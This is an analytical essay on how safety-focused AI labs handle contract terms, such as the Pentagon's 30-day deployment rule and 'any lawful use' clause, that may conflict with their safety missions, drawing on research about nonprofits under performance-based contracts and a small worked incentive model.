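# How safety-focused AI labs respond when contracts reward metrics that conflict with their mission

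## Safety missions, contracts and the possible responses

Some companies that build the most advanced AI systems began with a promise to make the technology safe, but they now depend on customers and investors who also want speed, revenue and freedom of use. The Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the US Department of Defense, called in its AI strategy for new models to be in use within 30 days of their public release and made this a primary criterion for buying them. A lab that has promised careful testing and wants more time to try a model in military settings risks losing the sale to a faster rival. It can reword its promise, sign the contract with reservations, refuse the 30-day term or give up the customer.

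### What makes a lab safety-focused

A safety-focused lab is an organisation that develops or tests advanced AI and has given safety as a reason for its existence in its charter, legal form or public commitments. The definition depends on this declared purpose, or mission, and not on how well the organisation behaves.

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, started as a non-profit. OpenAI (2015) aimed to advance AI in the way most likely to benefit humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", and argued that researchers free of financial obligations could concentrate on doing good. Safety was a small part of that text and has since become smaller. Conn (2015), in *OpenAI Announced*, reproduced the press release, in which OpenAI hoped AI would be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015)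 quoted the same words a day later. The copy now on OpenAI's website omits "safely".

OpenAI made a fuller commitment in its 2018 Charter, which expressed concern that the last stage of work on artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work) would become a race with no time for precautions. OpenAI promised that if a safety-conscious project with compatible values came close to AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and help it. Customers seem unlikely to pay for such a promise, so it is a fair test of whether a company will follow its mission when doing so reduces revenue.

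Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and Anthropic (2021) introduced itself as "an AI safety and research company" when it announced $124 million of investment. Its *Core views on AI safety* (2023) argues that many of the worst dangers may appear only in systems near human level, so safety researchers need to study the largest models. The company conceded that this forces a difficult trade-off, because its work must not hasten the deployment of dangerous technology, but too much caution would leave the most careful researchers studying systems far behind the frontier. Frontier models are expensive, so this plan required money from the start.

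Anthropic's legal purpose is vaguer. The company is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public benefit. The later versions of its certificate of incorporation, which Willison (2026) compared with earlier ones, commit the company to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long term benefit of humanity", a statement that does not mention safety. Alnoor Ebrahim, a scholar of nonprofit accountability, criticized OpenAI's current wording for the same omission, telling Fortune (2026) that nobody can easily hold a board to safety if the mission does not mention it.

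Labs describe themselves as "safety-focused", and outsiders dispute the label. Matuschak's note *Anthropic* objected that the company's account of its views never discusses incentives, although founders, funders and staff would all face enormous ones to accelerate. A Los Angeles Times column, *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), compared the purpose in the company's share prospectus to Google's old motto, "Don't be evil", which the columnist thought had largely turned out to be wishful. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) complained that the same prospectus played down to investors both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

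No one knows how much of its resources a lab should devote to safety, so the amount doesn't settle whether it is keeping to its mission. Anthropic put about 6% of the computing power for its AI research into safety work during a sample week in July 2026, according to the Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. The figure is the company's own, covers only that week, and leaves out any safety work that depends more on people than on computing power.

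### What a contract can reward or demand

Contracts affect a lab's behaviour through performance metrics, selection criteria and use conditions. A performance metric is a measured result that determines payment, renewal or further investment. In the Pentagon's strategy, for instance, figures for usage and mission impact are the main basis for deciding which AI efforts keep their resources. Those efforts are the Pentagon's own programmes, however, and no published contract with a lab ties payment to the figures. A selection criterion is a standard a client uses to choose between suppliers before signing a contract, such as the 30-day rule. A use condition defines what the client may do with the product. One example is the "any lawful use" wording that the Pentagon wants in all its contracts for AI services.

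Performance metrics, selection criteria and use conditions each leave the lab with a different kind of choice. Under a performance metric, a lab can drift from its mission without anyone deciding to, as staff spend a little more effort each quarter on what is measured. A selection criterion can also influence labs that never win the contract, since they can see what the buyer prefers. A lab must either accept or refuse a use condition, so the conflict is more likely to become explicit.

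That is probably one reason why most public evidence on AI labs concerns conditions on how their technology may be used. Another is that few of their contracts are public. In the best-documented dispute, Anthropic refused to lift restrictions on how the Pentagon could use its technology, and the Pentagon labelled the company a national security risk and barred it as a supplier (CNA, *Anthropic points to AI dangers, soaring sales in IPO filing*). The dispute did not involve a score or target. Research on charities that work under contract deals mostly with metrics and reporting rules, so its lessons apply only partly to a dispute over permitted uses.

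### Dependence and drift

The more a lab needs the money, the more these terms influence it. Resource dependence is the degree to which an organisation needs one funder, client or supplier to survive. Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik built a theory on it in 1978, which Tremblay-Boire explains in *Change Can Be Good*, a draft paper on Canadian charities. Organisations cannot produce everything they need, so one gains power over another when it holds something the other must have and cannot get elsewhere. The dependent organisation then adapts to the holder's preferences or looks for other providers.

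Pfeffer and Salancik thought it a mistake to define an organisation by its mission, because organisations change their goals and take on unrelated activities whenever survival requires it. On this view, mission drift is to be expected and is not scandalous. The term refers to a gradual change in what an organisation does, away from its founding purpose and towards what its funders reward.

Tremblay-Boire also predicts that an organisation's problems will depend on how many funders it has. If there are only a few, each can steer its programmes towards the funder's own aims. No single funder has that power when there are many, but applications and reports use time and money that should go to the mission. She expects competition for funds to make both problems worse once an organisation feels threatened.

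Anthropic does not fit this scheme neatly. The Los Angeles Times reported that its five largest customers supplied about 25% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026 and that none supplied more than 10%. It therefore does not depend on any one client. However, many of those customers can stop spending at any time, while the company owes fixed payments for computing power, which total roughly $500 billion by the newspaper's count and $800 billion by Mowshowitz's. It also had $131 billion on hand. It could withstand offending one customer, even a large one, but not customers in general, so it is better described as dependent on growth.

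The opposing view is that an organisation's mission should determine which money it takes. Young (2005), in *Mission-Market Tension in Managing Nonprofit Organizations*, argued that talk of a "double bottom line" is misleading because mission is the bottom line and money is a means to it. On this view, managers should ask how far the mission requires the organisation to survive and grow. OpenAI's Charter and Anthropic's *Core views* imply different answers. The Charter's promise to stop competing implies that OpenAI's mission could succeed without OpenAI in the lead, whereas Anthropic's case for frontier research gives the company a standing reason to keep up. Young was describing how managers ought to think, and he conceded that organisations naturally tend to pursue survival and growth and that people often judge leaders by whether they achieve them.

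Some evidence suggests that outside pressure explains less than Pfeffer and Salancik supposed. In *Taking Nonprofits at Their Word*, Berlan (2013) analysed 14 years of data on 152 internationally active nonprofits, along with four case studies, and found little support for the idea that change is mainly a response to outside forces. The case studies pointed to coalitions inside the organisation, which compete until one coalition's reading of the mission prevails. Of the 52 charities that Tremblay-Boire consulted in 2011, 15 had a funder that tried to impose or modify an activity. Only three complied, and one of them later returned to its old structure. Others negotiated or refused.

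I would not lean too hard on that last figure.

The charities were assessing their own steadfastness, as Tremblay-Boire points out, and two thirds had revenues under $500,000. Those that found it harder to raise money than five years earlier also more often had trouble balancing funders' demands with their mission. The evidence supports the claim that dependence on funders leads to requests for change and that organisations grant some of them, which is a weaker claim than the 1978 theory makes.

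Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that market demand supports the company's mission. Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025) reports him saying that businesses want models they can easily control and understand, which are also the models needed to avoid disaster. This argument is plausible for reliability but applies less to use conditions, since a client may want a model that obeys it and is free of the supplier's restrictions.

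### How organisations respond

A much smaller organisation illustrates the range of responses well. *Beyond Antagonistic Nonprofit Accountability*, a Virginia Tech dissertation by Christensen (2013), examines an American refugee resettlement agency under the pseudonym New Star Services, using documents, observation and interviews from 2002 to 2012. In the early 2000s, more than $1 million of the agency's yearly budget of $1.5 million to $2 million came from federal refugee funds.

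The agency's managers often accepted the funders' norms. They kept applying for grants whose conditions created heavy paperwork for staff, and they replaced volunteer sponsors with paid professionals even though many in the agency saw the benefits of volunteers. One of them described this as having "sold out".

At other times staff ignored the rules. The state's guidelines counted any job for a refugee as enough, but one staff member used connections to get a vascular surgeon from Belgrade a job as a surgical assistant in a hospital. Ten years later, he and his wife, also a doctor, were accepted as medical residents. Staff helped some families beyond the five years that the funding covered and left this out of their reports. They also estimated figures, which one staff member said took her an hour at most, compared with about three hours for the proper method. One interviewee resigned from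 her paid job and returned as a volunteer so that she could help refugees without the funder's requirements. Christensen also found that managers and funders sometimes negotiated changes to the reporting rules.

The study covers one charity and draws on staff's accounts of their own motives, so it shows which responses exist but offers little evidence of how common they are. It clearly illustrates decoupling, which means keeping a formal commitment on paper while following something else in daily practice. New Star's staff satisfied the funder in their paperwork while serving the mission in their daily work. A company can do the reverse, keeping its mission on paper while its daily work serves the customer, and outsiders would struggle to see this.

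Two older classifications help to sort the options. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), Albert Hirschman wrote that people unhappy with an organisation can leave (exit) or press for change (voice), and that loyalty keeps them there long enough to try voice. Christine Oliver (1991) listed five ways organisations respond to outside pressure: acquiescence, compromise, avoidance, defiance and manipulation (actively trying to change the demand or whoever makes it). An AI lab's possible responses correspond roughly to Oliver's terms, as follows.

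| Response | What the lab does | Nearest of Oliver's terms |
|---|---|---|
| Change the commitment | Rewrites its promise so that the client's term no longer breaks it | Acquiescence |
| Comply in form | Keeps to the wording of a commitment while practice follows something else | Avoidance |
| Accept with limits | Signs the client's term but keeps technical safeguards, such as refusals trained into the model | Compromise |
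| Refuse and contest | Rejects the term and argues, lobbies or sues | Defiance, sometimes manipulation |
| Leave | Ends the contract or declines to bid | Avoidance |

Oliver's "avoidance" covers both a lab that hides what it is doing and one that gives up the contract. These are nearly opposites for anyone trying to hold a lab to its commitments, so Hirschman's "exit" is a better name for giving up the contract. Accepting a contract with limits and refusing one of its terms both involve his "voice", since the lab keeps arguing its position instead of leaving.

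Outsiders can find it hard to recognise when a lab has changed its commitment. Berlan quotes the management scholar Mark Moore, who says nonprofit leaders do this by restating the mission more abstractly, and the new version then justifies something they already wanted to do. A purpose as broad as benefiting humanity makes this easy. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) restated OpenAI's mission without repeating the Charter's promise to stop competing. He named no customer or investor as the reason, and the omission is weak evidence that a contract influenced the change.

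Leaving can mean that a lab drops a client or that employees quit the lab. Anthropic was started by employees who quit OpenAI. Dario Amodei had been OpenAI's vice-president of research and his sister Daniela its vice-president of safety and policy, and at least nine other OpenAI employees joined them, according to AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million*.

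## What paying for measured results does to organisations with a purpose

A performance metric can draw an organisation away from its mission even when everyone who works there still believes in that mission. In the early 1990s, economists explained how this happens. Much of the field evidence comes from American job-training, welfare and juvenile-justice programmes, in which governments pay or grade contractors by their results. That evidence is less relevant to use conditions.

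### Why people neglect what nobody measures

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, tried to explain why so many employees earn a fixed wage even when their employer could measure output and pay for it. They argued that most jobs contain several tasks, and the employer can measure only some of them. A bonus on a measured task makes people work harder, but it also draws their attention away from the others. Their opening example was an American debate over paying teachers according to pupils' test scores. Supporters expected more effort, while opponents, who preferred a fixed salary, expected teachers to give up on curiosity, creative thinking and good writing in order to drill the basic skills in the tests.

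The opponents are right under conditions that the model specifies. Suppose a worker divides their attention between two tasks and finds an extra hour equally burdensome on either. The worker will then do both only if an extra hour earns the same on each. A task that nobody can measure earns no bonus, so an employer who needs both tasks done must pay no bonus for the measured one either.

For example, a homeowner can check whether a builder finishes on time but cannot measure courtesy, care over detail or good advice. If the job is worthless without these qualities, the best contract pays a flat fee, even when the builder is indifferent to financial risk. A reward for punctuality would make the builder focus entirely on speed. Under a flat fee, the builder has no reason to favour one task over the other and will do what the owner wants.

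This result depends on an assumption that most earlier models left out: people willingly do some work without extra pay. Staff at an organisation with a mission have a great deal of this willingness, and the organisation's unmeasured work depends on it. In the model, a bonus leaves that willingness unchanged but draws effort towards measured work by offering a stronger incentive.

Holmstrom and Milgrom described two ways to protect an unmeasured task besides cutting the bonus on the measured one. An employer can restrict what else people may do, since restrictions can replace incentives when performance is hard to assess. It can also give the easily measured tasks to one person and the rest to another, and offer strong incentives only to the first.

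### A worked example

A small calculation with invented numbers shows how far effort can shift. An organisation chooses an amount of effort x for the work its client measures and an amount y for its mission. The client pays a bonus b for each unit of x. The organisation itself values each unit of y at m, which stands for its own motivation. Effort becomes more costly as it increases, and k, a number below 1, measures how far the two kinds of work compete. The organisation maximises

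bx + my − (x² + y²)/2 − kxy

It adds effort of each kind until the gain from a little more equals the cost, so b = x + ky and m = y + kx. Solving the two equations together gives

x = (b − km)/(1 − k²) and y = (m − kb)/(1 − k²)

as long as neither comes out below zero. The bonus enters the formula for y with a minus sign, so a higher bonus reduces mission effort although the organisation cares about its mission exactly as much as before. The table sets m at 1 and k at 0.5.

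| Situation | Measured effort x | Mission effort y | Organisation's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| No contract | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Bonus of 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Bonus of 2 | 2 | 0 | 2.00 |
| Bonus of 2, with a red line of y ≥ 0.5 | 1.75 | 0.5 | 1.91 |
| Client insists on y < 0.5, organisation walks away | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |

Doubling the bonus from 1 to 2 eliminates the mission work, y. The decline is gradual, since each rise of 0.1 in the bonus lowers y by only about 0.07, and mission drift would look like this from inside the organisation. To keep y at 0.5 by conviction alone when the bonus is 2, the organisation would have to value its mission 37.5% more than it did at the start.

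The organisation loses much less if it sets a red line. If it commits to never letting y fall below 0.5, its payoff falls by less than 5%, because the effort it moves out of measured work was adding little to that payoff. The client loses an eighth of the measured work. The organisation's loss grows faster than the floor, so raising the floor from 0.5 to 1 quadruples the loss. A larger bonus also increases the loss. At a bonus of 3, the 0.5 floor reduces the payoff by 0.34 instead of 0.09.

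Now suppose the client will sign only if mission effort stays below 0.5. An organisation that keeps its red line must give up the whole contract, and its loss rises from 0.09 to 1.50. An organisation without a red line loses nothing, because it had already let its mission effort fall to zero.

The loss from refusing then depends on what other clients offer. It is 1.33 if a second client offers a bonus of 1 and no such clause, but returns to 0.09 if that client offers 2 and accepts the red line. Resource dependence enters the calculation through the value of the next-best customer.

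The table shows only the organisation's payoff and leaves out what the public loses when y falls to zero, which for a safety mission could be most of what matters. The example also assumes that the two kinds of work compete, which Dario Amodei in effect denies when he argues that businesses want controllable models. If k were −0.5, so that each kind of work made the other easier, a bonus of 2 would raise mission effort to 2.67. Whether metrics threaten a mission is therefore partly a factual question about whether the two kinds of work hinder or help each other.

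### How training centres met their targets

The Job Training Partnership Act of 1982 set up what became the largest federal training programme for poor Americans, with more than 600 local centres. A centre that met its targets, mainly for trainees' employment and wages, could add as much as 20 to 30% to its regular budget. Staff could spend the money only on later trainees, not on personal bonuses. The centres are therefore more like mission-driven organisations than salespeople on commission, because they wanted the reward for the sake of their work.

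In the programme's first decade, the main target was the share of trainees in work when they formally left. The rules gave centres up to 90 days after training ended to record this. *An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives* (Courty and Marschke, 2004) found that centres tended to sign off trainees with jobs immediately and keep unemployed ones on the books in the hope that they would find work. According to *The Performance of Performance Standards* (Heckman, Heinrich and colleagues, 2011), a book of studies on the programme, this timing raised the reported employment rate from 47.0% to 58.3%.

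Centres also had a reason to time their sign-offs around the end of the year. Suppose a centre with a 60% target has signed off 100 people, 66 of them in work, and has another 20 unemployed people waiting. It can sign off ten of them and still meet the target exactly, so it holds the other ten over to the next year. A centre far above the target can sign off all 20. So can one that has already missed the target, because it has already lost the prize and the count restarts in the new year. Courty and Marschke found that, as this reasoning predicts, centres doing either very well or very badly signed off unemployed trainees sooner in the last three months of the year than centres close to the target.

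Courty and Marschke concluded that this manipulation did real harm beyond distorting the scores. Training raised earnings less in centres that manipulated their timing more, although badly run centres may simply both train poorly and manipulate their figures. Stronger evidence is that centres were more likely to cut training short in June, the last month of the programme year, and that people who trained in June gained less from it, most likely because staff were busy with the figures.

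### Whether the targets tracked lasting results

Even honest reporting would not have helped much if the targets measured the wrong thing. A trainee's wage on leaving the programme includes whatever that person would have earned without it, and only a comparison with similar people who received no training can show how much the programme added. *The Performance of Performance Standards* (Heckman, Heinrich and Smith, 2002), a paper that predates the book of the same title, uses such a comparison from 16 centres, where researchers had randomly assigned accepted applicants either to the programme or to a control group that could not use it for 18 months.

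Nobody can observe the same person both with and without training, so the three economists compared groups. They sorted adults into 43 overlapping groups by characteristics such as age, schooling and work history, estimated how much training had raised each group's earnings and employment over 18 and 30 months, and checked whether the groups that scored well on the official measures had also gained the most. Overall, they put the correlation between short-run scores and long-run benefit at essentially zero. In one of the comparisons, hourly wages on leaving training explained about 3% of the variation in earnings gains between groups, and in many cases higher scores went with smaller gains. The clearest exception was adult men's employment three months after leaving, which was somewhat related to their later earnings.

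One reason is that good training often leads people to study further. They earn less at first and more later, so a successful course can look like a failure if earnings are measured too early. Five other studies of employment programmes had results ranging from strongly negative to mixed. The most favourable result came from a scheme that trained similar people for a single occupation, where further study was unlikely to distort the figures.

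A metric may also track the real goal less well once money depends on it. The 2011 book by Heckman and colleagues describes a test of this. If people distort their work to meet a target, the link between the target and the real goal should weaken after the reward begins. Courty and Marschke found some evidence of this when the programme introduced new follow-up measures. A target that predicts success well in past data can therefore mislead once a contract rewards it.

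Florida's juvenile-justice contracts had a similar problem. Private organisations ran most of the state's residential programmes for young offenders. The Department of Juvenile Justice aimed to reduce reoffending and tracked each programme's reoffending rate for a year after release, but it rewarded and sanctioned contractors on "quality" scores that measured how well they complied with their contracts. Using five years of records, Carboni and Fyall (2014), in *Contract Responsiveness or Program Effectiveness*, found no significant correlation between those scores and low reoffending. The connection also weakened over time as emphasis shifted to the scores. Both nonprofits and for-profit companies showed the mismatch, but it was smaller among nonprofits. This conference paper is good evidence that the scores did not track the department's goal. It is weaker evidence that the scores led contractors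 to neglect rehabilitation, since a poor measure would fail to track reoffending even if nobody changed their behaviour.

### Creaming

When a contract rewards results instead of improvement, the easiest way to score well is to choose people who would have succeeded anyway. This practice, called creaming, was the most common criticism of the training programme. A study of Tennessee estimated that the share of participants who found jobs would have fallen from 70.7% to 61.6% if eligible people had joined at random.

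Part of that gap comes from self-selection rather than from the centres, and people with the least schooling often did not know the programme existed. Research that examined each stage of joining separately at four centres still found signs of creaming at the last stage, where staff had the most influence. Applicants who were Black, had little education, came from poor families or had no recent job were less likely to enrol even after a centre had accepted them.

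Caseworkers in Corpus Christi, Texas, did the opposite and favoured applicants with poor earnings prospects, although this lowered the centre's score and so its chance of extra money. Heckman and colleagues attributed this to a preference for helping the needy and warned against generalising from one centre. Still, the case shows that people with a strong enough sense of purpose can resist a metric, at least where they also make the decisions. Managers elsewhere gave their staff and suppliers less discretion. The Cook County centre in Illinois wrote performance targets into its contracts with training providers and set them well above the state's targets for the centre, in case some providers fell short.

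Creaming also did less damage than critics had assumed. Among women, the benefit from training was much the same from the 20th to the 90th percentile of earnings, so within that range, choosing either the more employable women or the harder cases would have made little difference to the total benefit. The three economists concluded that the objection to creaming has to rest on fairness.

After American states began publishing report cards on health care providers, the providers took on patients who were less severely ill, and researchers who studied the change judged that it left people worse off overall. No client paid the providers by their scores, but patients use report cards to choose a hospital. Evidently a supplier can distort its work to look good to future customers even if no existing contract rewards it for doing so.

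### The case for paying by results

Contracts that pay by the hour also have problems. Before 2006, Indiana paid contractors by the hour to find jobs for people with disabilities, and state counsellors complained that contractors kept supplying services without placing anyone. The state then switched to paying for milestones. For clients who needed the most support, a contractor earned $1,200 for an agreed plan, another $1,200 once the client had worked for a week, $1,864 after four weeks and $4,000 when the client had held a suitable job for 60 or 90 days.

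Lu's University of Maryland dissertation, *The Performance of Performance-Based Contracting in Human Services* (2014), compared Indiana with neighbouring Michigan, which kept paying by the hour. Lu matched clients in the two states on characteristics such as age, disability and schooling, then compared how results changed between 2004–2006 and 2007–2009. Relative to Michigan, the odds that an Indiana client found work rose by about 50%, and those who found work did so 72 days sooner and worked 1.3 hours more a week. Their weekly pay also rose by $4.37, but that difference could be due to chance.

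Part of the 50% comes from a decline in Michigan. Lu estimates that the odds of employment rose by roughly 24% in Indiana and fell by 17% in Michigan. The later period included a severe recession. Lu found that growth, unemployment and wages had followed broadly similar paths in the two states, which makes the comparison reasonable, but it relies heavily on that similarity.

The most striking result for the multitask theory is that hours and wages did not fall, although the milestones did not reward contractors for raising them. Lu interprets this as efficiency without a loss of quality. Hours and wages may not have fallen because Indiana's contracts set minimum standards for both and required both the client and the employer to be satisfied. These terms work like the floor in the worked example, except that here the state imposed it. A British experiment with team bonuses at Jobcentre Plus,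 the public employment service, had a similar outcome: job placements increased, while the less precisely measured aspects of quality barely changed.

Lu could not follow clients over the long term, and could not test for creaming because the data covered only people already admitted to the programme. In interviews with five state counsellors and seven people who worked for contractors, the counsellors were mostly satisfied, saw no strong evidence of creaming, and thought higher fees for difficult cases had helped. Contractors enjoyed their new freedom but still preferred hourly payment. Lu noted that contractors might be using early meetings to drop unmotivated or difficult clients, and that the pressure to place people quickly could lead to jobs that did not suit them.

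Defenders of such contracts can also reply that bad results call for better metrics. Heckman and colleagues wrote in 2002 that nothing in their findings ruled out a successful system, and they recommended long-term studies to discover which early measures predict lasting benefit. The theory also supports this reply, because the better a client can measure the neglected task, the safer it is to reward the other one.

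Around 1990 the training programme's officials stopped relying on whether trainees had a job when they left and began to measure whether they had one three months later. They also dropped a target for low costs, which they blamed for short and shallow training. The first change seems to have encouraged courses that raised long-term earnings. But without the cost target, centres offered more classroom vocational training, which produced the smallest gains of the main types, and this cancelled out the benefit. Some centres also met the new measure by giving short-term help, such as travel allowances, that helped people stay in work until the follow-up date.

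Staff learn through their daily work how to influence a score before the officials who designed it find out. A chapter in Heckman and colleagues' book gives this explanation and advises treating a metric as something that needs constant repair. For many public bodies, according to the chapter, the repairs probably cost more than the metric is worth. Koning and Heinrich (2013) report that some governments have returned to fixed payments or taken the work back in-house.

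Better metrics can therefore solve the problem if the client can observe the real goal soon enough to correct the measure. Indiana could see whether somebody still had a job after 90 days, but finding out whether training had changed that person's life took a randomised trial and up to 30 months of follow-up.

### What charities did about it

Some charities have lost funding by keeping to their mission. Kelly and Ross-Martin's *Performance-Based Contracting in New York City* quotes a nonprofit that made "a conscious decision to serve families as long as they needed us" and said the city cut its contract as a result. The decision is a real instance of the red line in the worked example, and the city penalised it financially without forbidding it.

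Others used other funding to pay for what the contract left out. For *When the Private Sector Competes*, Sanger (2001) interviewed contractors and officials in Houston, Milwaukee, New York and San Diego County after the 1996 welfare reform, which required states to move large numbers of people into work. Performance contracts there favoured quick placement and few specialised services. Large nonprofits could use donations and foundation grants to give clients the extra help they needed. An executive at one New York charity said her organisation regarded government contracts as paying only part of its costs.

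Smaller charities often never got the chance to accept or refuse contracts that paid for results. New York replaced hundreds of small contracts with 17 large ones for 13 providers. Contractors were paid only after achieving results, so they needed enough capital to wait, which commercial firms could get from investors. One Milwaukee nonprofit with assets of just $20.3 million won a $37 million contract. Many community groups survived as subcontractors on terms that did not cover their costs. Nine others joined an alliance under a larger nonprofit, SEEDCO, which handled the management and information systems for a $7.4 million contract.

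Kelly and Ross-Martin reported that larger organisations had a similar advantage in New York 15 years later. In their survey of 53 nonprofit employees, these organisations were more likely to have won performance contracts, though specialist staff for data or grant writing helped at any size. Asked what would help most, 40% chose more say in how the city structured the contracts and 26% chose more say in the outcomes and milestones. City officials replied that they did invite comments on draft plans, and one staff member recalled a draft that drew only one response, from someone in Thailand. Both complaints may be fair, since nonprofits said the city never acknowledged their comments and officials said procurement rules prevented real conversation.

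Paying for results also moves financial risk to the organisation that does the work, which can change its choices even when the metric is sound. Benjamin (2008), in *Bearing More Risk for Results*, draws on earlier organisational research to argue that a charity bearing this risk may prefer a modest result it can be sure of to a better one it might miss. One funder she examined graded the neighbourhood groups it supported with a 12-page scoring system, which included a count of the residential blocks each group had contacted or organised. She worries that pressure to deliver specified results can work against such groups' purpose, which is to build lasting trust so that residents can act on their own problems later. The argument is plausible, but it is based on two funders and their grantees.

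Some contractors did leave, mostly for financial reasons. Some of Indiana's dropped out under pressure from the new payment terms. In the four welfare cities, Sanger expected that large companies might leave once the easy cases had gone, and that by then many of the charities that could have replaced them would have closed or moved on to other work. None of these studies describes a charity that gave up a contract to protect its mission. The charities that cared most about their mission tended to stay, and they raised money, accepted cuts or bent the rules, as New Star's staff did.

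### What carries over to AI labs

The basic mechanism should apply to any lab whose client or investor rewards something easy to count, such as usage, revenue or speed of release. Much safety work is hard to count, and a lab knows far more than its clients about how to make a model look good on a test. The hospital report cards are probably the closest parallel to the Pentagon's 30-day deployment rule.

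Better metrics seem a weaker remedy for AI. A control group can eventually show whether a training programme worked, but nobody can run a comparable trial to find out whether an extra month of testing prevented a rare disaster. A client could therefore reward a poor measure of safety for years without discovering the mistake. Some safety properties are easier to check, such as how often a model helps with a forbidden request, but a contract that paid only for those would draw effort away from the others, as test-based pay was expected to do in schools.

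The most obvious difference is that Anthropic is larger than the charities in these studies, which struggled to wait a few months for payment. It has the cash to absorb a cut like the one the New York nonprofit accepted, and it could pay for unrewarded safety work out of other income, as the larger charities did with donations. But donors usually share a charity's purpose, while most of a lab's other income comes from customers and investors who have their own preferences.

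Labs probably also have more bargaining power than the charities did. New York could choose among dozens of charities and set its metrics with little input from them, while only a handful of companies can supply a frontier model. A lab has less of an advantage, though, if a rival will accept terms it refuses.

The number of buyers matters at least as much. A New York charity that trained welfare recipients had in effect one large customer, the city. An AI lab has good alternatives to any single commercial client, but the Pentagon is its only buyer for American military work. The worked example suggests that a lab can still afford to refuse work that crosses a red line if its commercial sales are large enough, as long as the Pentagon does nothing beyond withdrawing its own contract.

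## What US government AI contracts reward

The Pentagon's first contracts with the leading labs were small enough that a lab could afford to lose one. In July 2025, its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. *Pentagon Awards Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI Contracts* (Bowden, 2025) describes them as two-year contracts for prototypes. The Pentagon could pay each lab up to $200 million but did not promise the full amount. Anthropic's cash in 2026 was more than 600 times that maximum.

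The labs were to develop agentic workflows for several kinds of military work. In these workflows, a model carries out a series of steps with little supervision. CDAO named no specific products in its announcement, and no score that would decide payment. A prototype contract is probably worth more to a lab as a route to later orders than for the money. Six months later, the Pentagon set out how it would choose suppliers for those orders.

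### The January 2026 strategy

On 9 January 2026, Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, signed its AI strategy, one of three memoranda issued that day. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) summarises the memoranda for contractors. Four of Hegseth's instructions matter most to a lab with a safety mission.

| Instruction | Kind of reward | Who must meet it | Deadline |
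|---|---|---|---|
| Report deployment speed every month | Performance metric | The Pentagon's own project leaders | Monthly |
| Put new models into use within 30 days of public release | Selection criterion | Labs that want future orders | None given |
| Measure models' "objectivity" with benchmarks | Selection criterion | Labs that want future orders | Benchmarks ready by 9 April 2026 |
| Allow "any lawful use" | Use condition | Any company that sells the Pentagon AI services | In contracts by 8 July 2026 |

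The speed metrics cover seven flagship projects. One of them, GenAI.mil, offers commercial models to the Pentagon's three million staff, and another develops AI agents for battle management, from planning a campaign to carrying out strikes. Project leaders show their progress to two senior officials each month. Every military department, combatant command and agency also had to name at least three more projects, and CDAO ranks them by speed and impact.

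These metrics could undermine a lab's promise to test a model for a particular job before anyone relies on it. A project leader whose ranking depends on speed will tend to see another month of tests as a delay, and a lab that wants the next order has a reason not to ask for more testing. Speeding up hiring, contracting and paperwork, which Hegseth wanted too, does not create this conflict. However, he also listed testing and certification among the "blockers", and he created a Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement not set by statute. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, gave the reason that "speed defines victory in the AI era", according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*.

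In the Department of War strategy, Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", which could mean two things. AI researchers use "alignment" to mean that a model reliably does what people intend, and in that sense he would be accepting less safe models in return for speed. The word can also mean agreement between departments. The passage is about how fast projects move and doesn't make clear which he meant, so the quote isn't clear evidence that the strategy rejects the labs' mission.

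The 30-day rule is easier to reconcile with a safety commitment. The 30 days start at public release, so a lab can comply by finishing its tests beforehand. Hegseth set no deadline for the release itself, and the period never begins for a model that a lab keeps private. But 30 days may be too short for a lab that wants to release a model to the public first, learn from the faults that ordinary users find, and test it on military tasks before giving it to military users. The lab could postpone the public release, but it would give up commercial sales to protect a military one, and it would face the same choice with every new model.

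Hegseth asked for a delivery schedule that "enables" deployment within 30 days and called this "a primary procurement criterion". Under that wording, a slower lab could still win an order on other grounds.

The objectivity benchmarks are meant to exclude models with ideological "tuning" that keeps them from answering truthfully. In R Street's *Tech leader*, a critic named Dalton called the 90-day deadline unrealistic for such a difficult problem. The aim suits a safety mission, since a model that misleads its users is dangerous, but the benchmarks could penalize the refusals that labs train into their models. If a benchmark counted every refusal as a failure to answer truthfully, a model that declined to explain how to grow a dangerous pathogen would score worse than one that explained it. A benchmark could avoid this problem by including only questions that no lab has a safety reason to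 refuse.

The Pentagon's October 2026 AI procurement guidance relies more on documents than on scores. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's head of contracting policy, John Tenaglia, sent buyers template language to carry out President Trump's 2025 executive order against "woke AI". The order requires models that federal agencies buy to be truthful and politically neutral, and to acknowledge uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete. According to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*, suppliers may have to provide their acceptable use policies and, depending on the risk, details of their training, evaluations and safeguards. A supplier has 15 business days to answer a written complaint about an output. Compliance is a material term of the contract, so the Pentagon has grounds to act if the supplier fails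 to correct a violation.

A safety-focused lab should have little objection to the disclosure rules, since they give the client more information about how the lab's model was tested. The complaints procedure is harder to judge because it could expose politically slanted answers, but an official could also use it against a cautious answer that the lab had good reason to prefer. Tenaglia let each part of the Pentagon adapt the templates, so practice may vary.

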